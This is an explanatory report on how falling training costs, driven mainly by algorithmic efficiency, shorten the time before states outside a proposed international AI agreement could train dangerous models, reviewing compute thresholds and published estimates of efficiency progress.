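# Algorithmic efficiency and the shrinking lag before states outside an AI agreement reach dangerous capability

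## Why do efficiency gains matter to an AI agreement that some states have not joined?

Researchers have proposed international AI agreements, treaties under which states would limit how capable an AI system anyone on their territory may build. None is in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty article by article. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and the United States and China would lead the effort. Other governments might want an agreement for narrower reasons, such as keeping AI from helping people build biological weapons. Either way, the parties want to stop anyone from reaching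 some level of capability, and they must decide which states have to join for the agreement to be effective.

An AI agreement would naturally need to include the states that could build a dangerous system. Few states can do so at present, because training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive chips. But the cost of training a model to any given level falls every year, which brings it within reach of more states. An agreement that covers every capable state when it is signed can therefore have gaps a few years later, even if every party complies.

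### What an agreement would limit

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on huge quantities of text or other data and adjusts the parameters to improve the output. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication.

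Developers do this arithmetic on AI chips, processors specialised for training or running AI models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and confines any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to declared facilities open to inspection. The ban starts a little below the amount of computation used to train strong models of mid-2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

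Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit what models can do than limit computation itself, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's size, data and training compute to its error on the task it trains on. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that these laws predict overall error well but are much less reliable for particular skills, which can appear suddenly.

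Testing a model after training is too late for some purposes. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the parameters of the top open models take up only about one terabyte, so a state that has trained a dangerous model could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can also run on a handful. To stop a model from existing, the parties need a rule that applies before training starts, based on a quantity they can know in advance.

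Compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or talent. Data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy; Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely a state may police it. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and sellers can withhold. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, which makes it difficult to hide. Taiwan's TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

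Compute is only a proxy for risk, as its defenders acknowledge. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call compute thresholds the best tool currently available for identifying potentially risky models, but say they are not sufficient alone. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call limits on large training runs an imprecise way to reduce risk. Some specialised models fall below any practical limit. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what the general language model GPT-3 took, and similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon. The more serious weakness for an agreement meant to last, though, is that developers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations.

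### Two reasons why training gets cheaper

*Hardware price-performance* is how much computing speed a dollar buys. It improves as manufacturers fit more transistors on a chip and design chips around the operations AI needs. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It improves when researchers find better network designs, training procedures or data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two in a single measure, *compute investment efficiency*, which relates the money spent on training compute to the performance of the resulting model.

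Money is converted into model performance in two steps. Hardware price-performance is a function *H* that turns the money spent, *i*, into a number of operations, *b* = *H*(*i*). Algorithmic efficiency is a function *A* that turns those operations into the model's performance, *p* = *A*(*b*). Together they give *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)). Both functions improve with time, so the same spending buys higher performance each year. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as the error rate on test data. Capability means what the model can do in the world, such as solving a coding problem, and is harder to quantify.

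In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 93% accuracy. In 2021, it cost $5.

The longer trends that Pilz and colleagues cite show roughly where the saving came from. The price-performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years, so it improved about fourfold between 2017 and 2021. The compute needed for 93% accuracy halved about every nine months, so it fell about 40-fold over the same period. Together, these trends predict a 160-fold fall in cost, and the actual fall was at least 200-fold. The estimate is rough because both trends are averages over longer periods, but on these figures algorithms account for far more of the saving than chips do. An image classifier of that era is also tiny beside a modern language model. For present-day AI, Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for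 a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year.

Cheaper chips let more people afford a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the run produces the same model as before. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same FLOP, so a limit expressed in FLOP becomes more permissive without anyone amending it. For example, 16 H100s need two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If developers learned to get from 10²³ FLOP what now takes 10²⁴, the same half-million dollars' worth of chips could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks, outside any declared facility.

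### The access effect and the performance effect

Each year's gain in compute efficiency lowers the spending needed to reach a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. The gain also raises the performance that everyone gets for a given amount of spending, which they call the *performance effect*. The distinction comes from an earlier paper on data efficiency by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe. A shorter version of the argument, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on AI.

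To show how the effects develop over time, Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups of actors and a "Capability X" that a model gains once its performance passes a certain level. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their own products, can spend a good deal but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. At first, nobody can train a model with Capability X. One step later the large investors can, since they were closest to the required level. Secondary actors can after the second step, and even an individual can afford to after the third.

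In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary for general readers, Heim and Pilz add a more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investors reach by the time the secondary actors reach Capability X. The large investors can therefore keep their lead as X spreads, unless they reach a ceiling on useful performance. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a real-world example of a leader reaching new capabilities first. It was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it showed abilities in mathematics and coding that earlier models lacked.

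This account depends on three simplifying assumptions, and a state outside an agreement may violate all of them. Pilz and colleagues assume that each actor's spending stays constant, but the leaders' spending has risen from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4. That increase widens their lead but does not delay the date when others can afford Capability X. A follower can bring that date forward by raising its own budget, and a government can do so far more abruptly than an academic laboratory can.

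They also assume that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. When leaders keep their methods secret, followers have to wait for leaks, hire people who know the methods, or rediscover them, so the access effect reaches them late.

The remaining assumption is that actors have only the capabilities of models they train. It errs in the other direction, by overstating how long followers take, because a follower can skip the training cost if a developer publishes a model's parameters or spies steal them. The three-step sequence is therefore best read as describing only the effect of falling costs. It further assumes that compute is the main difference between the actors, although Pilz and colleagues grant that a large training run also needs adequate data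 and skilled engineers.

### A coalition with a fixed membership

The *coalition* is the group of states that have joined an agreement limiting AI development. An *outsider* is a state that has not joined, or a developer working in such a state. A coalition's founders would sensibly begin with the states that can train a dangerous model today, which are home to what Pilz and colleagues call large compute investors. The access effect then lets secondary actors train such a model too, one after another, and some of them are in states the founders saw no need to invite.

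If algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a dangerous model below the permitted amount, the parties to an agreement can lower the limit, though they would then have to monitor smaller and more numerous clusters. States outside the agreement have accepted no limit, so the coalition can instead try to keep chips and know-how from them or put pressure on them. Barnett thinks that diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might manage a small number of non-complying states, but that enough untracked hardware in their hands could defeat the whole scheme. As algorithms improve, those states would need less hardware to do so.

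Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt globally, the next closest actor would likely catch up in a couple of years. They based these estimates on comparisons of each country's models in 2025, and they add that nobody knows how far the frontier was from superintelligence at that time. An actor could therefore catch up with the leaders without reaching a dangerous capability.

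### Lag and time to reach

The *lag* is the time between the leaders reaching a capability and an outsider reaching it. The *time to reach* a capability runs from a stated date until an outsider can train a model that has it, whether or not the leaders have built one. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a couple of years is a lag behind the 2025 frontier. The time to reach superintelligence would also include the time the outsider needs to get from that frontier to superintelligence.

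The two measures are easy to convert into each other while everyone keeps advancing. Suppose the leaders are one year from Capability X, an outsider trails them by three years, and all of them progress at the same pace. The lag stays at three years, so the outsider reaches X in four years.

Now suppose that the leaders form a coalition and stop where they are. The outsider catches up with them after three years and reaches Capability X after four. Because the leaders never reached X, there is no lag to measure for it, but the outsider's time to reach it is still four years. A government that tracked only the gap between the outsider and the leaders would see it close and might conclude that the halt had brought the danger nearer. On these assumptions, the halt did not change the date when the outsider reaches X.

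A halt would probably have some effect on when an outside state reaches dangerous capability, because that state's pace depends partly on what the leaders do. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that produce better algorithms, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) infers that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress too. A coalition that stopped would also stop producing new methods and models for others to copy or steal. But an outsider that sees a chance to be first has a reason to spend more. The net effect depends on how much of the outsider's progress came from the leaders.

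Pilz and colleagues expect a pause in development to work only while few actors can train the models in question. The longer the pause lasts, the more actors can train them because of the access effect, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that even global coordination and strict oversight of compute would give full control. A pause also removes a source of warning. When leaders reach a dangerous capability first, governments have what Heim and Pilz call a critical period to study it and prepare defences before others reproduce it. If the coalition has stopped short of Capability X, an outsider may be the first to develop it, and the coalition must estimate in advance when that will happen from trends in chips and algorithms.

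## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

Researchers usually express the fall as a yearly factor. At a factor of 3, a capability that takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training today will take 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. In 2026, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI collected the published estimates for language models, and their margins of error range from 1.1 to 300. A limit set in FLOP would lose little of its effect over five years at a factor of 1.1, but nearly all of it within one year at a factor of 300.

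### Two ways of measuring

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, and finds each model that reached it with less training compute than every earlier model that did. The researcher then plots these models' compute against their release dates, with compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a tenfold increase. If the compute needed falls by a constant factor each year, the points lie on a straight line, and its slope gives that factor.

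Suppose the first model to score 50 points took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2024, and by July 2025 another model reached the same score with 10²⁴. The compute needed fell eightfold in a year and a half. The yearly factor is the total fall raised to the power of one over the number of years, or 8^(1/1.5) = 4. A fourfold fall in a year is two halvings, so the halving time is six months.

The other method fits an equation to many models at once, including those that set no record. A simple version treats a model's capability as *k* × log₁₀(compute) + *b*, where *k* is the gain from using ten times more compute and *b* is the quality of the software (algorithms and data), which improves over time. Suppose ten times more compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and models with equal training compute score 5 points higher each year. The compute needed for a given score then falls by a factor of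 10^(5/10), or about 3.2, each year.

The line requires few assumptions but uses only a handful of models. The equation uses more data, but its factor is wrong if the researcher was mistaken about how compute, capability and date are related.

### The record up to 2023

In an early measurement from 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt popular open-source image classifiers and tested how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The compute needed had fallen 44-fold, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the halving time as 16 months between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year.

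Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues themselves applied the equation method to language models. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores for predicting the next word in text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They started from a scaling law in which the prediction error *L* depends on the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

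*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The constants *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted to the data. A bigger model or more data reduces the error, with diminishing returns. To account for algorithmic progress, the researchers assumed that each year's better methods have the same effect as multiplying *N* and *D* by fixed factors. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the product of those two factors is the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

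They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed scientific assessment, still gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with updated data kept the central figure but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

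This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason or use tools. It also averages uneven progress across a decade. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

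The trend may also not hold over long periods. Extended from 2014 to 2023, it implies that the compute needed fell about 22,000-fold, but no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold fall. This is partly because few early researchers ran very large training runs. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also indicate that some innovations help only at large scale.

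### Estimates for the years since 2023

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who led the work on the draft treaty, applied the line method to newer models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and used a separate line for each five-point step on the index.

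The lines disagree widely. The requirement fell about 2-fold a year at 50 points on the index and 30,000-fold a year at 45 points. The median is 16-fold a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher's average, which gives more weight to the more trustworthy lines, is nearly 60-fold a year, a halving time of two months. The median is the safer summary because the average depends heavily on the line at 45 points and would be about 25-fold without it.

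Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such rates. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an 11-fold fall that corresponds to about 47-fold a year.

Taking other published estimates into account, Scher expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and where the true rate lies in that interval affects whether the ban would still cover a given capability a year later. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the limit. If the requirement fell 20-fold in a year, a developer could match the model with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which the treaty would allow under monitoring. After a 200-fold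 fall, the developer would need 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, close to the 10²² where monitoring begins. After a 2-fold fall, the developer would need 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the ban would still cover.

Other researchers have tried to measure capability better. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many of them on one scale, which allows comparison of models that never took the same test. Its main estimate of algorithmic progress is about 6-fold a year, but other analyses of the same data gave 10-fold and 20-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI lists its estimate of algorithmic progress as 3-fold a year.

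Anson Ho led the 2024 and 2025 papers that bear his name. His best guess in 2026 is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from one day to the next.

The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. But Tadepalli wanted to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so half the weight goes to inference, the computation needed to use a model after training. The inference half comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, who tracked the price of using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of better hardware, they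 found a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

The other half combines three training estimates, none of which extends past 2023. They are the figure of 2.7 from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, a similar figure for image classifiers, and a figure of about 1.1 that counts just the gains that do not depend on the scale of training. The pooled figure therefore contains no evidence on how fast the compute needed for training has fallen since 2023, and it does not contradict the higher estimates for that period.

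The price of using AI models has fallen much faster than any of this. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* cites a fall of more than 280-fold in two years for models at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. But prices are a poor guide to what an outsider would need to train a model, because they also reflect better chips and commercial competition, and because developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run.

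| Estimate for language models | What it covers | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| MIRI (Scher), measured | Mostly pre-training compute, 2023–2025 | 16 (median), nearly 60 (weighted average) | Single lines from 2 to 30,000 |
| MIRI (Scher), expected | The following year | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2–50 (95%) |
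| Ho, Denain and colleagues, line method | Mostly pre-training | 10 | 2–400 (range) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Half inference, half training | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 (95%) |

### How far to trust the numbers

A trend line fitted to very few models can be implausibly steep. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Ho dismisses results like this as outliers and uses the median, though he says they weaken his trust in the method.

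Some early models also used far more compute than they needed, which exaggerates the improvement in later models. Scher checked this by removing two suspected cases, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold.

Errors in the compute figures bias the line method in a way that is harder to correct. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. The line method keeps only the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, so it tends to select models whose compute was underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis estimated that the compute needed fell about 200-fold a year, largely because of what Scher now believes were wrong figures for a couple of models. For the equation method, Scher points out that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated *k*, the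 gain from extra compute, from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

Developers also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks. A new model may have trained for a kind of test that did not exist when an older model came out, in which case its score overstates its general ability. Ho reduces his estimate only slightly for this, because some of the gain carries over to other tasks. The correction should be larger for an agreement about dangerous capabilities, because skill at designing a weapon, for instance, may lag well behind average scores on public tests.

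Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took only 3% of the compute. Researchers normally count only the smaller model's compute, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis where they could identify them. Scher included them, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones. Scher's choice is right for an outsider trying to match an existing capability, provided the outsider can get access to a stronger model.

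Post-training could bias the estimates in either direction. Most of the compute figures leave it out, so if newer models use more of it, the estimates overstate the savings. Scher thinks post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models, though some, such as Grok 4, used much more. However, estimates that look only at pre-training miss real improvements. Ho cites Davidson and colleagues, who found that single post-training techniques often improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would.

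Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also shift some of the compute from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million tokens (words or fragments of words) on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older Qwen2.5-72B. Scher replies that running costs usually matter little to a malicious actor, citing about $24 per successful cyber exploit. But they may matter to a state that wants to run many copies of a model on few chips.

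Whitfill's objection to the equation method may be the most damaging. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that software quality depends only on the date and not on the laboratory. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the estimate is biased if a laboratory's choice of compute is related to the quality of its algorithms. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also carry out the largest training runs, the method counts some gains from algorithms as gains from compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if the best laboratories use less compute than their rivals. Ho calls this potentially a devastating rebuttal and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate, which would reduce the factor from 2.7 a year to about 1.1.

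More recent data allow a partial check. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted a similar equation to 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, but allowed each major developer its own level of software quality. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times more efficiently than those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only about 2.3 times more efficient. With these differences separated out, the progress shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, far above 1.1.

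This does not fully answer Whitfill's objection, because models from the same developer also differ in efficiency. After Mertens and colleagues adjusted for developer and date, the most efficient tenth of models still used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth. If the more efficient models also tended to be smaller, the estimate of shared progress would still be too high.

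OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates from this that efficiency improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Several kinds of evidence therefore support a rate of about 3-fold a year. Rates of 10-fold or more rest mainly on trend lines through the models of the past few years that used the least compute, and there is good reason to expect those lines to fall faster.

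### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

*Catch-up progress* is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. *Progress at the frontier* is the contribution of better software to what the leading developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because researchers have to estimate how much compute the algorithms of 2020 would have needed to reach today's best performance. No one has trained a model that way, so they extrapolate from smaller ones.

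The line method measures catch-up progress directly. Estimates from equations that describe how performance improves with compute come closer to measuring progress at the frontier. The range Barnett cites, 3-fold to 60-fold a year, therefore combines two quantities: a long-run average for pre-training up to 2023 and an estimate of catch-up progress since then.

Catch-up is usually faster because followers can distil from the leaders' models or use them to generate training data, whereas nobody can distil a capability that no model has yet. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce that model's abilities with much less compute, but it will not produce a better model from the same 10²⁵ FLOP. Followers also know that the goal is achievable, and often have some idea how. The first model to reach a given level often uses more compute than necessary. Claude 3.7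 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3, fell in the same five-point band of Scher's index, and took much less compute by Epoch AI's estimates, a difference too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress.

The gap could in principle narrow or reverse. If extra compute adds less and less capability at the frontier, old algorithms would need enormous amounts of compute to match new ones, and frontier progress would look very large when measured in compute saved.

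The two rates can differ widely, as they do in data from Mertens and colleagues. The best model in their early period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which took nearly 5,000 times more compute. By their calculation, the extra compute alone was enough to explain the whole improvement in score. But the compute needed to score 15% on a broad knowledge test, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. These falls took at most the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, so they amount to at least 6-fold and 60-fold a year, compared with about 3.5-fold for the progress that all developers shared.

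These figures are rough, because Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of the compute behind large proprietary models and left out reasoning models. A score of 15% is far below any level that would worry a government. Scher's lines for more capable models do not suggest that the fall slows at higher levels, but they cover shorter periods.

For a coalition whose members have already built a dangerous model, the relevant rate is that of catch-up progress. A central estimate of 10-fold to 20-fold a year fits the recent evidence better than the traditional 3-fold, although an outsider without access to the leaders' models or methods would probably progress more slowly.

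The compute needed for Capability X may fall more slowly if the coalition has stopped short of it. Catch-up progress then brings outsiders quickly to the point where the leaders stopped, but beyond it they have no stronger model to learn from and must rely on frontier progress. The estimate of about 3-fold a year may be too high for them, because it comes from years when leading developers were rapidly increasing their compute, which Whitfill and colleagues assume contributes to algorithmic progress.

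## Can states with little compute use these gains?

The yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given capability is an average over developers with very different resources. A state with a few hundred chips benefits only if new methods work in small training runs. It also has to copy those methods or invent its own, and part of the reduction depends on having good data or stronger models to learn from.

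### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Before 2017, the standard network for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words of a passage at once, so developers can spread its training over many chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested whether a switch like the one from LSTMs to transformers saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one.

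The researchers, most of them at MIT, trained LSTMs and modern transformers of several sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and measured how much compute each design needed to reach a given prediction error. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an error that took the transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP. It needed 26 times as much to reach a lower error that took the transformer about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run.

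Four later improvements, by contrast, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested, so any developer can benefit from them, but the saving was small. The team removed them to recreate something close to the 2017 transformer, and found that together they had cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. Multiplying the gains measured one at a time would have predicted a factor of 3.43.

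To account for the progress of the past decade, the team extended its curves to the compute that leading developers used each year. At its estimate for the 2023 frontier, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the transformer would be about 725 times as efficient as the LSTM. Balancing model size and training data better contributed another 3.7-fold gain, and everything else 2.6-fold. The total gain since 2012 is about 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year, in the November 2025 version of the paper. The trend found by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

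A developer that never scaled up its compute would have gained far less from better algorithms. According to Forethought's commentary *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), the same results imply a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 for developers at the frontier, but a 155-fold gain for one that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These gains correspond to efficiency doubling about every 7 months at the frontier and every 13 months at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the smaller gain comes from one change, the switch to transformers.

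The extrapolation is a weak point. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions reach up to 10²³. The result depends heavily on the slope. Between the two measured points, compute rose 30-fold and the transformer's advantage rose about fourfold, which is 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Roughly calculated, continuing at that rate from 3 × 10¹⁶ to 10²³ FLOP would raise the advantage from 26-fold to about 14,000-fold. At 2-fold for every tenfold increase, the advantage would reach about 2,400-fold.

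The MIT team also acknowledges that few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, the team took its figure from earlier studies and treated the gain as a constant 2-fold. Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. They disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

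The figure of 2.23-fold a year compares ever larger models with the same LSTM, so it rises as the models grow even if algorithms don't improve. It therefore also doesn't measure how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. For example, a series of modern transformers trained on more and more compute grows 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. An outsider starting now would already use a transformer, so it would not gain from switching away from LSTMs.

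If a new design had a similar profile, that outsider's gain would depend on its scale. Suppose the design cut the leaders' compute needs 100-fold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and this advantage shrank 2.6-fold for every tenfold reduction in compute. A state with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would still get a saving of about 15-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP, but a hobbyist at 10¹⁸ FLOP would gain nothing. If the state bought more chips, it would benefit from both the extra compute and a larger saving.

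Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted innovations into two classes. Compute-independent innovations save a similar proportion of compute at any scale, whereas compute-dependent ones are useful in large runs but help little or even do harm in small ones. From the original papers, they estimated that the transformer, which they classed as compute-dependent, reduced the compute needed 20- to 50-fold. Layer normalisation, a compute-independent method of keeping the numbers inside a network stable, reduced it about 1.7-fold.

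They then trained two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together improved efficiency 3.5-fold in the smaller model and 1.8-fold in the larger. Two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model less efficient and had little effect on the larger one. This fits their theory, although neither method produced a gain at either size. The compute-independent results fit it less well, because those gains should not halve when a model doubles in size. Results from two models so close in size cannot show how the methods would behave in a run a million times larger.

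Much recent progress comes from reasoning training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems correctly. How much this training depends on scale is even less certain. Forethought argues that it probably works poorly in small models, because a model has to solve some problems before developers can reward it. The MIT team measured how the benefit of transformers varies with compute, but no one has done this for reasoning training.

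### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of a developer doing well with limited hardware. US export controls restricted the Chinese company's access to the best chips. The model's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target.

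In six months, about 640 chips running continuously could supply the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. At H100 prices, they would cost around $20 million, which many governments could afford. The 16 chips that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows outside declared facilities would need about 20 years. DeepSeek-V3 therefore shows that a state can train a strong model without tens of thousands of chips, but not that it could do so with a handful.

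The tenfold gap with Llama probably exaggerates what DeepSeek's methods achieved. Scher suspected that Meta had used more compute than it needed, and some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures. The hours also cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was never money but the bans on advanced chips.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3 were compute-dependent. Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, expects export controls to slow the discovery of such innovations but not stop it. DeepSeek had the engineers and chips to make these methods work in a training run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A state with fewer engineers or chips could fail to reproduce the result even with access to the same papers.

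### The cost of discovering an innovation

Chips also matter before the final run, because researchers need them to test ideas. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates how many they need. It lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each one. It also records the speed of the hardware, since some innovations need many chips at once but few operations in total.

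Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. One H100 could do all that arithmetic in about half a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations because they only rearranged a calculation without changing its result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which splits a model's training across many chips, took the equivalent of 50 H100s to test.

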